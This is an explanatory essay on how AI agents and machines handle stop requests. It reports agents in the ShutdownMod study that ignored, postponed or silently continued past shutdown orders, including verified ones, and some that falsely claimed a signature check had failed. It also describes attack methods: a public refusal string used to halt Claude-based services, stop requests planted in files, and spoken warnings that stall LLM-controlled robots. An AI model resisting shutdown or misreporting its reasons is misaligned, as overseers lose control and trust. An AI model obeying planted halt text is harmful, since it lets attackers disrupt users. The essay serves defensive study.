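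Anthropic also asks Claude not to undermine its legitimate overseers' ability to correct it or shut it down. Claude may object openly, but it may not resist through deception or sabotage. If Claude has strong evidence that somebody has stolen it or is bypassing the company's official processes, it should stop helping and become passive, but it still may not deceive, sabotage or resist a shutdown.

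This guidance works well when Claude knows who sent a message, but a stop request of unknown origin is harder to handle. Anthropic leans towards caution in such cases, so Claude should scrutinise requests that unlock behaviour more closely than requests to be more careful.

OpenAI relies more on ranking the sources of instructions. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* assigns every instruction an authority level, and the model should follow the higher-level one when two conflict. The first version of the Model Spec, quoted in Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, treated instructions inside quoted text, files and tool output as information rather than commands by default. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) kept that default.

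OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need good judgement in situations that their instructions don't address, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the ranking of sources fundamentally unchanged, so a stop request in a file presumably still has no authority of its own.

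The October version of OpenAI's Model Spec has a new section on oversight. OpenAI's models must actively support attempts to correct them or shut them down, and flag any sign that somebody has compromised that oversight. They must not evade monitoring or shutdown, as KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) also reported. But OpenAI now lists manipulation by third parties as a main source of risk. A stop request of unknown origin could be a shutdown attempt that the model should support or a manipulation that it should ignore. Authority levels would settle the question if the model knew who wrote the request, but a forger conceals that.

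The instruction to flag problems helps here because an agent that ignores a suspicious stop request can still tell its operator about it. If the request was genuine, the operator can then stop the agent another way.

Both documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, but the models may behave differently. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", as quoted by KIberblick.

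### When an unverified stop is cheap to obey

The case for obeying a stop request without checking it is that obeying a forged request can do less harm than ignoring a genuine one. Suppose an agent is sorting a user's photographs and receives a request to stop. If the request is forged and the agent obeys, the user loses a few minutes and restarts the agent. If the request is genuine and the agent ignores it, the agent may go on deleting pictures the user wanted to keep.

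A short calculation shows how far this argument goes. Let *p* be the probability that the request is genuine, *F* the cost of a false halt and *M* the cost of a missed halt. Stopping has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*, and continuing has an expected cost of *p* × *M*. Stopping is the better choice when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If obeying a false stop request wastes 10 minutes and ignoring a genuine one causes 10 hours of repair work, the agent should stop whenever the probability that the request is genuine exceeds 10 / 610, or about 1.6 per cent (roughly one in sixty).

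An agent should require stronger evidence that a stop request is genuine if stopping midway does harm. Suppose it has closed a company's old payroll accounts and has not yet opened the new ones. If stopping then would create 20 hours of work for staff, and missing a genuine request would still create 10, the agent should stop only if the request is at least 67 per cent likely to be genuine (20 / (20 + 10)). The agent may not know whether stopping would do harm, because it often cannot see what else depends on its work.

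Stopping an agent can also remove a safeguard, because some agents review code, screen payments or watch other models for signs of trouble. A thief would benefit from stopping the agent that screens payments. If an attacker stopped the monitors behind OpenAI's thirty-minute rule, a dangerous training run could continue because nobody was paged to halt it.

The number of agents also matters, though less directly. Stopping a thousand agents for ten minutes loses a thousand times as much work as stopping one, but a thousand agents that ignore a genuine order also do a thousand times the damage, so the threshold for obeying stays the same. Recovery may be harder with more agents, because an office can cover for one stopped agent by hand but perhaps not for a thousand at once.

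Attackers also have more reason to forge stop requests when many agents obey them without verification, because one sentence on a popular web page could stop every agent that opens it. If attackers plant a hundred forged requests for every genuine one, *p* falls to about 1 per cent, below the 1.6 per cent threshold in the photograph example. Obeying unverified requests therefore makes sense only while few people forge them.

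An agent can estimate *p* better by considering where a request appeared. Operators have little reason to put halt orders in a column of sales figures, whereas a message in the user's own chat window probably comes from the user. This supports Anthropic's more relaxed attitude to requests for caution that arrive in a conversation. A user who falsely claims to be the operator may still be entitled to stop the agent, so the false claim does little harm, but putting text in a spreadsheet doesn't entitle anyone to stop it.

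The agent should also limit what it does in response to an unverified request, which the Discord agent failed to do. It is safer to pause and ask the operator, leaving files and passwords alone. The delay is short while the operator is at a desk, but an agent that pauses at midnight may lose the whole night. Anthropic recognises this problem in the constitution and asks Claude to look for ways to ask a person while continuing with useful work. That helps with ordinary doubts, but an agent that keeps working after a genuine stop order has failed to obey it.

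### The test string that stopped Claude

Until May 2026, anyone could halt many services built on Claude by getting a particular string of characters into the text the model read. Anthropic had created the string, which always triggered a refusal, for testing. Its automated filters can cut off an answer partway through without explanation, and developers need to know that their software can handle this. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* gave them the string so that they could test this without writing a forbidden request.

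Attackers could use the string too. Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, listed the places where an outsider could put it, including support documents, log files and shared chats. As with Poland's radio-stop signal, nothing in the string identified its sender, and its text was public. Unlike a sentence in plain English, the string also gave the model no chance to assess whether the request was plausible.

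One copy of the string could cause a long outage. Anthropic tells developers that refusals will continue until they remove the part of the conversation that caused the first one or clear the history. Software that sends the whole stored conversation to the model with each request would therefore keep failing until somebody found and removed the string.

Frichette also pointed out that a user could plant the string in their own session to escape an automated compliance check. Frichette listed one reported use in the wild, in malware. The title of that report refers to "vibe reversing", which suggests that the malware's author wanted to stop analysts who use AI to reverse-engineer programs. Frichette gave no figures for how often this happened or whether it worked, so the report is evidence only that somebody tried the method.

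Anthropic has since changed its system so that the string no longer has this effect. Frichette had blamed the weakness on how developers connected Claude to untrusted text, and recommended that they filter out the string, watch for sudden rises in refusals and have a person or a simpler program ready to take over. That advice was sound, but every developer had to act on it, whereas Anthropic's change protected them all at once.

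A filter can find a fixed string, but people can ask an agent to stop in more ways than any filter could list. When a request is in ordinary language, the outcome therefore depends largely on how the model responds.

### How ShutdownMod works

Biyani and colleagues published the most detailed test of those responses in October 2026. In their method, ShutdownMod, they cut short a record of an agent at work, insert a stop request, and give the record to a model as though the work were its own. The model's next reply shows whether it would stop. The researchers blocked any commands in the reply from running.

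They used three collections of programming work:

- *SWE-bench Verified* consists of faults to repair in real software projects.
- *Terminal-Bench 2* consists of tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a computer.
- *SWE-chat* consists of recorded sessions between developers and a coding agent.

The researchers took 50 tasks or sessions from each collection. They inserted requests at ten points in each, using six wordings, and tested seven models, for a total of 63,000 tests. The models were Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, Anthropic's Fable 5, Grok 4.6 and three Chinese models (Kimi K3, Qwen 3.8 27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro).

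One wording was a plain request to stop. The others announced an emergency halt by a human overseer, an incident that had taken down the company's live service, a scheduled shutdown, the cancellation of the task, or that the model had nearly reached its limit on the text it could process. All the requests in the main experiment were genuine. The control software signed each one together with the task's identifier and the time, and gave the agent instructions in advance for recognising the operator's key. Each request ended with a reminder that it was signed and that the agent could check the signature.

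The agent could stop, postpone the stop, refuse, or ask the control software to check the signature. If the signature was valid, the agent still had to decide whether to stop.

### Signed requests

Most models stopped most of the time. Overall, models failed to comply 0.8 per cent of the time on SWE-bench, 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 per cent on SWE-chat. The researchers had first run a smaller experiment on the two benchmarks, with 300 tests per model on each. In that experiment, the requests were unsigned and the agents could not check them. The table gives the Terminal-Bench results of both experiments in per cent.

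| Model | Non-compliance, with check | Non-compliance, without check | Stopped, with check | Stopped, without check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7 | 47.5 | 73.9 | 52.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5 | 6.7 | 71.5 | 93.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9 | 29.1 | 94.1 | 70.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1 | 4.0 | 98.8 | 96.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4 | 7.3 | 99.4 | 92.7 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3 | 3.7 | 99.7 | 96.3 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0 | 23.0 | 93.9 | 77.0 |

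The non-compliance figures make the check look more effective than it was, because the researchers scored the two experiments differently. Without the check, they counted every reply other than a stop as non-compliance. With the check, they put replies that neither stopped nor continued the task, such as empty or badly formatted ones, in a separate category. It is fairer to compare how often the model stopped. Fable 5 failed to stop in 23.0 per cent of tests without the check and in 6.1 per cent, not zero, with it.

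The comparison reverses for DeepSeek, which stopped in 93.3 per cent of the tests without a check and only 71.5 per cent of those with one. In a fifth of its replies in the signed experiment, it neither stopped nor continued the task. These may have been formatting mistakes, since the signed procedure required replies in a strict form, but a reply that the control software cannot read does not help an operator waiting for the agent to stop. A more secure halt channel can cause missed halts simply because it is harder to use.

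Something other than the signature check probably caused much of the improvement in the other models. Kimi stopped in 94.1 per cent of the signed Terminal-Bench tests but verified the signature in only 27.2 per cent, so it must have stopped without verification in about two thirds of them. GPT-5.6-Sol verified the signature in 6.9 per cent and stopped almost every time. These models may have responded to the reminder that the request was signed, which a forger can copy, or to the instructions saying that a trusted operator might send a signed request. Fable 5 verified 83.1 per cent of the requests and Grok 83.6 per cent, so they would have been much more likely to notice a bad signature.

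The results also varied with the type of work. Qwen's non-compliance in the signed tests was 0.9 per cent on SWE-bench, 6.1 per cent on SWE-chat and 11.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench. A developer who tested it only on SWE-bench would have underestimated its non-compliance on the other two. The three collections used different software and scoring rules, which may account for part of the gap.

A company's written guidance also does not guarantee that its models will stop when asked. A side experiment tested 19 models with the plain request to stop and no signature check. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 failed to comply in 44 per cent of 50 SWE-bench tests, while Opus 5 and Fable 5, from the same company, complied every time.

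### Why agents carried on

A separate AI model sorted the agents' explanations for not complying. These explanations may not reveal the real cause, but their differences matter for designing a halt channel.

On Terminal-Bench, the agent called the request suspicious in 38.6 per cent of the non-compliant replies to signed requests. Most of these replies came from Qwen, and few of the agents that doubted a request used the check that could have shown whether it was genuine. The incident message aroused the most suspicion. Qwen failed to comply with it in 27.5 per cent of tests, compared with 3.5 per cent for the plain request to stop. A stop request that sounds like an emergency can therefore be less effective than a short, plain one, at least with this model.

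Other agents put the task first, some because it was nearly complete. Kimi once verified a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because its repair was "complete and unsubmitted". Some agents treated the budget warning as a reason to hurry, although it was an instruction to stop at once. This warning alone also explains much of Fable 5's poor result without the check. Fable 5 failed to comply with it in 70 per cent of the Terminal-Bench tests, compared with an average of 13.6 per cent for the other five wordings.

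Many agents did not stop and gave no reason. In 77 per cent of the non-compliant replies in the experiment without signatures, the agent neither stopped nor registered a decision to postpone or refuse. In most of these, it continued the task. An operator who watches only for explicit refusals would miss these cases, so operators should also check whether the agent has stopped.

Agents sometimes failed to comply with a stop request even after the control software had confirmed its signature. Such cases made up 60.8 per cent of the non-compliant replies on SWE-chat, 25.1 per cent on SWE-bench and 11.4 per cent on Terminal-Bench. They were rare, at roughly 300 of the 63,000 tests, but doubt about the sender does not justify them.

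Some of the non-compliant replies were probably mistakes. In 18.5 per cent of those from SWE-chat that the researchers could classify, the agent accepted the request and asked for no extra time, but then chose the command to postpone instead of the command to stop. A clearer menu might prevent that mistake, but it would not stop an agent that understands a verified order and chooses to finish its work.

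### Requests planted in files

The researchers also tested false halts, where the correct response was to continue. They hid the message about a human overseer in data files, program code and database results that agents read during Terminal-Bench tasks. There were 32 planted requests for each model and no signature check.

The next table compares these results with the failures to obey genuine requests in the experiment without signatures. The third column covers only genuine requests worded the same as the planted ones.

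| Model | Genuine requests not obeyed, all six wordings | Genuine requests not obeyed, same wording | Stopped by a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0% | 0 of 50 | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 7.3% | 0 of 50 | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 3.7% | 0 of 50 | 12 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 6.7% | 0 of 50 | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 29.1% | 0 of 50 | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 23.0% | 2 of 50 | 1 of 32 |
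| Qwen 3.8 27B | 47.5% | 9 of 50 | 0 of 32 |

Biyani and colleagues conclude that agents with no way to check the source of a stop request trade one failure for another, either obeying planted requests or ignoring genuine ones. Gemini obeyed nearly every genuine request but also 81 per cent of the planted ones, while Qwen obeyed no planted requests but only about half of the genuine ones.

The researchers single out DeepSeek as a partial exception because it was the only model that had less than 10 per cent non-compliance on genuine Terminal-Bench requests and also stopped for fewer than 20 per cent of the planted ones. The exception is weak, because DeepSeek still stopped for about one planted request in six, and on SWE-bench it had the highest non-compliance of the seven models without a check, at 16.0 per cent.

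The tradeoff looks less severe when requests with the same wording are compared. Kimi did as well as DeepSeek, and Fable 5 arguably did better than either, missing two genuine requests and obeying one planted request. These models seem to have distinguished a message at the end of the terminal's output from one inside a file. Their other failures to stop involved wordings that the researchers never planted, so the experiment doesn't show how Fable 5 would have responded to a planted budget warning.

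It is also debatable whether ignoring the "genuine" requests was always a mistake. They arrived without proof that they were genuine, in tool output, the text that programs return to the agent. Anthropic and OpenAI both tell their models not to take orders from tool output, so an agent that carried on may have been following its developer's rules. If so, the fault lies with the operator for sending halt orders through a channel the agent has learned to distrust.

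Thirty-two tests is a small sample. A model that never stopped could still have a true stop rate of up to about 9 per cent, and the difference between Fable 5's one stop and DeepSeek's five could easily be chance. Gemini's 26 stops are too many to explain by chance. Twenty of the 32 requests were in program code, so the totals mostly reflect how models handle requests written in code.

### What happens when a signature is false

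ShutdownMod doesn't show whether agents would ignore a stop request whose signature had failed verification, which is the most important question about forged orders. The planted requests were unsigned, in an experiment where agents could not have checked a signature, and every signature in the main experiment was genuine. According to the appendices, every check that the control software accepted in the two benchmarks came back as verified, so no agent ever received a negative result.

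A few agents claimed that a signature had failed, giving this as their reason in 4.7 per cent of the classified non-compliant replies on SWE-chat and in 2.4 per cent or fewer on the benchmarks. The requests were genuine, so an agent that invents a failed check is using a safeguard against false halts as an excuse not to stop when it should.

Biyani and colleagues could fill the gap with their existing method by sending some requests with a damaged signature, some signed by the wrong key, and some with the reminder but no signature. They could also copy a valid request from one task into another. The signature covers the task's identifier, so a check should reject the copy, but only if the agent requests one. GPT-5.6-Sol is an obvious candidate for such a test because it tends to stop without checking. A cleverer forger might plant a stop request with a fake message confirming its signature,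 hoping the agent would mistake the message for a reply from the control software.

The existing tests also cover only programming, and they measure an agent's first decision, not whether the program really ends. An agent that prevented its operator from ever sending a stop request would pass. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Two other AI models judged how likely the records were to come from tests. They rated the Terminal-Bench records as almost certain to be tests, with an average score of 0.975 out of 1. SWE-chat scored 0.788, close to the 0.807 they gave to records of real use. Four of the seven tested models gave no non-compliant replies on SWE-chat, which is encouraging, but the judges' scores don't measure whether the tested agents recognised the tests.

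Operators can take the decision away from the model without waiting for better tests. In ShutdownMod, the control software checked the signature and then let the agent decide how to respond. The software could instead check every signed order itself and end the agent's program as soon as the signature proved valid. The agent then couldn't refuse a verified order or choose the wrong command, and the operator could train it to ignore stop requests in files without losing control of it. The software would still need a way to hand over tasks that are dangerous to interrupt.

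A stop button in the user's messaging app could sign the order and send it straight to the control software, so the user would not have to handle any keys. With such a button, Yue could have stopped the mail deletions from the phone.

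## Robots halted by spoken warnings

The operators in ShutdownMod needed a secret key to sign their halt orders, whereas a factory worker who sees a colleague's sleeve caught in a machine can hit the red emergency stop button without a key. The international standard for these buttons, ISO 13850, calls for a stop that works at all times, takes a single human action and overrides the machine's other functions, according to iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery*. IDEC, which makes stop switches, quotes a clause that places the buttons at operators' control stations and wherever else a risk assessment finds they are needed, such as entrances and loading zones.

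The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), a law on machine safety, takes the same approach. Manufacturers may restrict some functions to certain categories of operator, but the emergency stop overrides every operating mode, and the section on emergency stops requires no proof of identity. Restarting takes more care, because the stop command stays in force until somebody deliberately releases the device, and releasing it permits a restart but does not trigger one.

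This open design works because whoever presses the button has to stand next to it. That keeps out anyone who cannot enter the building, and colleagues can usually see who pressed it. One press stops one machine or one section of a production line, and whoever resets it can first look for the danger. The protection is weaker in public places. On British trains, for example, people have set off passenger alarms maliciously.

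The EU regulation also requires manufacturers to design control systems that withstand foreseeable malicious acts, but only acts that lead to a hazardous situation. A forged stop that interrupts production without creating a hazard arguably falls outside that rule.

### Traffic cones on driverless cars

In July 2023 a San Francisco group called Safe Street Rebel posted a video showing that people could immobilise a driverless taxi by putting a traffic cone on its bonnet. The group opposed the expansion of the robotaxi companies Waymo and Cruise (Taylor, 2023, *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis with one simple trick*).

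A reporter from Mission Local (2023), a neighbourhood news site, watched four members stop three cars in one evening. On their busiest night that week, they made about ten stops, sometimes stopping the same car twice. According to fleet figures in KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones* (2023), the companies ran roughly 400 cars in the city at night, so even that night the members stopped at most about 2.5 per cent of them. The disruption stayed small because they had to reach each car in person.

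It did much less to deter the protesters. They wore masks, rode away on electric bicycles and spoke to reporters anonymously because they were unsure whether the protest was legal. No driver or colleague was there to challenge them. They tried to avoid cars with passengers, but the windows were dark, and they once carried a cone up to an occupied car.

A false halt was also harder to undo than on a factory floor. KSL TV's *San Francisco activists use orange cones to thwart robotaxis* (2023) reported that a car stopped with a cone stayed where it was until a technician came to reset it. The protesters said company crews could arrive within ten minutes, but the car might block a traffic lane in the meantime.

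Mission Local wrote that the cars treated cones as signs of an emergency. Waymo said this was a misunderstanding of how its vehicles work. Neither Waymo nor Cruise answered when NPR asked why a cone could disable their cars. Ziwen Wan, a doctoral researcher who had studied open-source driving software, told NPR that designers make such software very cautious because safety violations are so serious. Wan's findings did not come from Waymo's or Cruise's systems.

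Waymo called the protests vandalism and said it would report interference to the police. In August 2023 the state's utilities commission voted 3–1 to let both companies carry paying passengers at all hours. Days later the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) got Cruise to halve its fleet because of a collision with a fire engine and other incidents, not because of the cones.

Cruise lost its permit after a crash that October. A human driver had knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then moved again, dragging the pedestrian 20 feet. A machine that resumes on its own can make an accident worse even after stopping correctly. Factory stop buttons guard against this by requiring a deliberate reset.

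The California DMV previously learned of stalled driverless cars only through social media and the news, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The DMV's new rules require companies to report every time a driverless car gets stuck in a traffic lane and needs a person to move it. The DMV's *Order to Adopt* lists what a report must contain, including how long the car was stuck and how it was moved. The list does not include the cause, so the reports may not distinguish a car stopped by a traffic cone from one stopped by a software fault.

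### Clearing driverless cars from an area

California has meanwhile created a way to stop or redirect these cars remotely. Section 38751 of its Vehicle Code, as published by FindLaw, took effect in July 2026. Companies must answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, and the person who answers must be able to immobilise a car. An official can also order a company's cars to leave or avoid an area, and the company has two minutes to pass the order on to them.

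Firefighters have good reason to want this, since San Francisco's police and fire departments had counted 55 cases in six months of driverless cars getting in the way of rescues. But it removes the protection of requiring someone to be at the car to stop it. A protester with a cone has to find each car, while someone who convincingly impersonates a dispatcher could clear one company's cars from a whole neighbourhood.

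The law allows officials to send these orders by "commonly available communication methods", but the section does not specify how a company should check who sent them. A company that fails to keep its cars out of the area could have its permit restricted or suspended, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Like the fines in the AI Kill Switch Act, these penalties encourage staff to obey an order before checking who sent it.

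Officials who want to use the system must notify the company, which then has 30 business days to give them the information they need to start. The company could add authentication at this step by also giving each agency login details or a signing key.

### A household robot that hears a warning

An attacker can give a forged halt order to a robot that takes spoken instructions by playing it through a cheap hidden loudspeaker, without being in the room. Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots*, tested how easily short safety warnings would stop such a robot. They also considered an attacker who breaks into an online speech-recognition service and inserts warnings for a whole fleet of robots at once.

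The experiment used four models that can interpret text and images: Google's Gemini-3-Flash, OpenAI's GPT-5-Nano, and the Chinese models InternVL3.5-38B and Qwen3-VL-32B. Each model controlled a simulated household robot. It received a computer-generated picture of a room, a task such as fetching a baby's bottle, the conversation so far and a written transcript of what the robot had supposedly heard. It then had to choose one of 25 actions.

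The researchers added one or more of 15 warnings to the transcript. Some were commands to stop and others described a hazard. The warnings used only ordinary words, and the attacker needed no knowledge of the model.

Steinberg and Gal used two main measures:

- The *attack success rate* is the share of trials in which the robot stops outright.
- The *disruption success rate* also counts trials in which the robot calls a person or merely acknowledges the warning instead of getting on with its task.

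The second measure can count sensible behaviour as a failure. One hazard warning stopped the robot outright in only 5 per cent of trials but disrupted it in 59 per cent. A robot that hears of a possible danger and fetches a person has arguably done the right thing, even if the warning is false.

The experiment used no physical robot, and the researchers inserted the warnings as text, so it did not test whether a microphone would pick them up over household noise or whether speech recognition would transcribe them correctly. Steinberg and Gal therefore limit their claims to the model's decision. Delays in real motors or errors in real sensors could change what happens after that decision.

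### Telling the model to distrust what it hears

The researchers compared seven sets of standing instructions, one of which included no guidance about distrusting sound. The table covers the five warnings most effective at stopping the robot. Each disruption figure is the average of the four models' rates.

| Instruction to the model | Stopped outright, average | Stopped outright, lowest and highest model | Any disruption, average |
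|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 67.6% | 45.0% to 84.0% | 72.1% |
| Obey only the registered operator's voice | 57.8% | 39.0% to 94.0% | 69.5% |
| Compare the warning with the camera image | 30.6% | 10.4% to 71.0% | 49.7% |
| Slow down and alert the operator instead of stopping | 24.2% | 7.9% to 45.0% | 53.0% |
| Reason through four checks before stopping | 22.0% | 12.0% to 34.0% | 42.3% |
| Distrust all audio | 11.7% | 1.7% to 30.0% | 40.9% |
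| Wait for three consistent warnings within five seconds | 9.1% | 0.0% to 30.0% | 40.9% |

The undefended figure is high partly because it covers only the strongest warnings. Across all 15 warnings, undefended models stopped in 9.6 to 40.4 per cent of trials. Without any warning, they stopped in fewer than 0.5 per cent, so the warnings caused the stops.

Neither of the two best instructions is a good solution. A model that waits for three warnings will ignore a person who has time to shout only once, while an attacker can play three. When told to distrust all audio, every model responded to fewer than 7 per cent of genuine hazards, and GPT-5-Nano responded to only 0.6 per cent. The models were following the instruction, but this behaviour is dangerous in a robot that works around people. Under the EU machinery regulation, machines designed to learn and act with some autonomy should, where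 relevant, respond to people adequately and appropriately. A robot that ignores shouted warnings arguably fails to meet this requirement.

The paper does not give the corresponding hazard figure for undefended models, so it is unclear how much of the failure the instruction caused. Descriptions of hazards rarely stopped the robot under any instruction. The most effective description stopped it in 10.9 per cent of trials, averaged across all the models and instructions.

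Written instructions were also an unreliable control. Models given an instruction not to stop because of sound alone when the camera showed no threat still stopped in 24.2 per cent of trials.

### When a robot stalls instead of stopping

Steinberg and Gal conclude that these instructions change the form of the disruption without removing it. Qwen is the clearest example. When told to distrust all audio, it stopped outright in only 10 per cent of trials, but in another 88 per cent it produced a message acknowledging the warning and stating that it would carry on. The model can choose only one action at a time, so each acknowledgement replaces a step towards finishing the task. If the warnings keep coming, the robot may get very little done.

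The pattern is much weaker in the other three models. Their average disruption rate fell from 64 per cent with no defence to 22 per cent when they were told to distrust audio. Under the same instruction, Qwen's disruption rate was only 31.5 percentage points higher with a warning than without one, which means it also stalled or stopped in about two thirds of the trials with no warning.

Longer conversations support the researchers' conclusion better. In a test with four exchanges, the model's input included its own earlier replies. The instruction to distrust audio kept outright stops between 0 and 16.5 per cent, but disruption ranged from 30.7 per cent for Gemini to 78.7 per cent for InternVL. An operator who counted only complete stops would miss most of the disruption.

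Real driverless cars have had a similar problem without any attacker. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars handled more than 7,000 traffic lights that had gone dark. The cars sometimes asked remote staff to confirm that it was safe to proceed, and so many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, according to a Waymo statement quoted by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. Cars in the fleet stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. Emergency dispatchers phoned Waymo 31 times to get cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. If a company makes its robots check every warning with a person, it needs enough staff to answer many robots at once.

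### Why checking the speaker's identity failed

Telling the models to obey only the registered operator's voice reduced the average stop rate by less than 10 percentage points, and it made two models more likely to stop. InternVL's rate rose from 45 to 57 per cent and Qwen's from 84 to 94 per cent. The models could not follow the instruction because they received only a transcript, which leaves out the pitch and accent that software could compare with a recording of the operator.

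Labelling the speaker substantially helped only one model. In one version of the experiment, the transcript marked the operator as verified and the source of the warning as unknown. Across all the warnings and instructions, these labels cut InternVL's stop rate from 11.8 to 4.9 per cent, but Gemini and Qwen stopped slightly more often with them. The models could disregard the labels, as they could the verified signatures in ShutdownMod.

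Safety training does not seem to be the main cause either. The researchers tested a version of Qwen with much of that training removed, and it stopped in 14.5 per cent of trials, compared with 13.8 per cent for the original. They suggest the weakness comes from the model's general tendency to follow instructions. However, they tested this on only one model, and the altered version was so unreliable that it often failed to continue its task even without an attack.

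### Why two different warnings work better than one repeated

Playing different warnings stopped the robot more often than repeating the same one. In a separate test with the six strongest warnings, a single warning stopped the robot in an average of 62 per cent of trials across the four models. Playing the same warning twice stopped it in 57 per cent of trials, two different warnings in 83 per cent, and three different warnings in 91 per cent.

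Steinberg and Gal think that the models treat different warnings as independent evidence of the same emergency. Suppose the chance of real danger is 1 in 100, and a warning is five times as likely when there is danger as when there is none. One warning raises the chance to about 5 per cent, two independent warnings to about 20 per cent and three to about 56 per cent. But if one loudspeaker plays all three, the second and third add no new evidence, and the chance should stay at about 5 per cent. The model cannot tell from the transcript that the warnings share a source.

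The models' written reasoning fits this explanation. When they stopped after two different warnings, their reasoning referred to more than one type of signal 63 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent after a repeated warning. The researchers also tested whether several warnings simply give the attacker more chances to hit on an effective one, by comparing two commands to stop with one command and one description of a hazard. The mixed pair did slightly better, at 31.3 against 28.0 per cent, even though hazard descriptions were much weaker on their own. This supports the researchers' explanation but does not prove it, and they call it a hypothesis.

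The paper's summary overstates the effect. It says two different warnings are at least twice as effective as repeating one, but in the test with the six strongest warnings, the ratio ranged from almost exactly 1 for Gemini to just under 2 for Qwen.

The models were also better at dismissing false warnings they could check. A false warning about a spill on the floor, which they could look for in the camera image, stopped the robot in only 2.4 per cent of trials. A false warning about a fault inside the motor stopped it more than four times as often, because the motor was not visible on camera and the models had no temperature reading. Giving the robot's safety software that reading would let it reject the false warning and still act on a real fault.

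### Checking a warning before it reaches the model

Steinberg and Gal recommend moving the decision out of the model. Software could verify the speaker's voice before passing the words to the model, or a separate safety system could decide when to stop the robot. They also suggest a hardware interlock, a circuit that prevents movement under set conditions whatever the model decides. They did not test any of these alternatives, so their experiment shows only that instructions are a poor defence.

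*Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on AI-controlled robots, similarly argues that every piece of information should carry a record of who sent it, how recent it is and which actions its sender is allowed to influence. Checking how recent a message is would also guard against someone replaying a recording of the operator's voice. The survey also warns that overly cautious safety monitors can cause frequent false stops, and that large models may be too slow to supervise fast movements.

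Voice verification would make the robot ignore a visitor, a child or a new colleague whose voice is not registered, although any of them may be the first to see the danger. The factory button avoids this problem because it works for anyone who can reach it. A robot should therefore keep a physical stop button that works without the model, even if it accepts other spoken orders only from registered people.

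A person whose arm is pinned by the robot may be unable to reach the button, so a simple circuit could stop the robot at any loud shout while a sensor detects someone within its reach. Otherwise, a spoken order would still have to pass the slower identity check. A hidden loudspeaker could still cause false halts when somebody was close by, but it could no longer stop a robot working alone.

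## Stops that expire and permissions that lapse

After somebody presses a factory's emergency stop, the machine stays off until somebody resets it. A malicious press can therefore cause harm for as long as the reset takes. Making the stop expire can limit that harm, because the system resumes by itself after a set time. Another design puts the time limit on the permission to run, so the system halts unless somebody keeps renewing that permission. Blocking a halt order then cannot keep the system running for long.

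### Lido's single-use pause

Expiring stops are common in blockchain finance. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly. It can store programs, called smart contracts, that hold and move money according to fixed rules. If a contract contains a mistake, a thief who finds it may empty the contract within minutes, and there is no bank to step in. Many contracts therefore include a pause function, which someone must be authorized to use.

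Lido pools customers' ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, and earns rewards by helping to run the network. Holders of its voting token, LDO, vote on changes, which takes days. For emergencies, Lido introduced a contract that can immediately pause other contracts. Lido's *GateSeal* describes it as a "one-time panic button".

According to Lido's *Emergency Brakes*, any three members of a six-person committee can trigger the main GateSeal. The seal then pauses the chosen contracts, including the one that handles customers' withdrawals, and can never be used again. When the pause expires, the contracts resume automatically.

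Lido fixes the length of the pause when it creates each seal, up to a maximum of 14 days, so the committee cannot choose it. The first seal paused contracts for six days, according to *Lido V2 GateSeal Committee*. *GateSeal Renewal for 2025-2026* proposed 11 days, calculated as twice the time LDO holders need to react, plus one day. That allows for one failed five-day vote and a second attempt.

Each seal works only once because someone with three stolen keys could otherwise block withdrawals indefinitely by starting a new pause whenever the last one ended. An unused seal expires within a year. Lido wanted the expiry to be inconvenient so that it would keep looking for a replacement that did not depend on a small committee.

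LDO holders can vote to extend a pause. Under *LIP-28*, a Lido governance proposal, a second committee can also extend one until a vote lifts it, but only if the first committee has already triggered a pause and Lido's governance is in a state of dispute. A dispute begins when customers object strongly enough to delay the voters' decisions. The second committee has the same six members as the first, but five of them must sign, because the effect lasts longer and there is less need to hurry.

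### What an impostor could do with three keys

If an impostor steals three of the six keys and triggers the seal, customers cannot withdraw their ether for 11 days. The impostor cannot take the money, change the contracts or repeat the pause. LDO holders could vote to end the pause sooner, but on Lido's 2026 timings a vote takes five days and a compulsory delay adds at least four more, so voting would save at most two days.

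That may still be worth the effort. Customers who need money during the pause can sell the tokens that represent their deposits, probably at a discount. An impostor who has bet on the token price falling could profit without touching any deposits.

The forged halt also uses up the seal. Lido must then create and check a new one and vote to activate it. If the first vote fails for lack of turnout, two votes and the delay take 14 days, so the contracts would resume three days before a new seal was ready. An attacker who knew of a flaw could forge a halt first and exploit the flaw during those three days. But the forgery would give Lido's engineers 11 days' warning that something was wrong.

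An impostor with five keys would also control the second committee, because it uses the same keys. During a governance dispute, the impostor could extend the 11-day pause until LDO holders managed to lift it. Giving the second committee different signers would make that harder, though Lido would have to find and train them.

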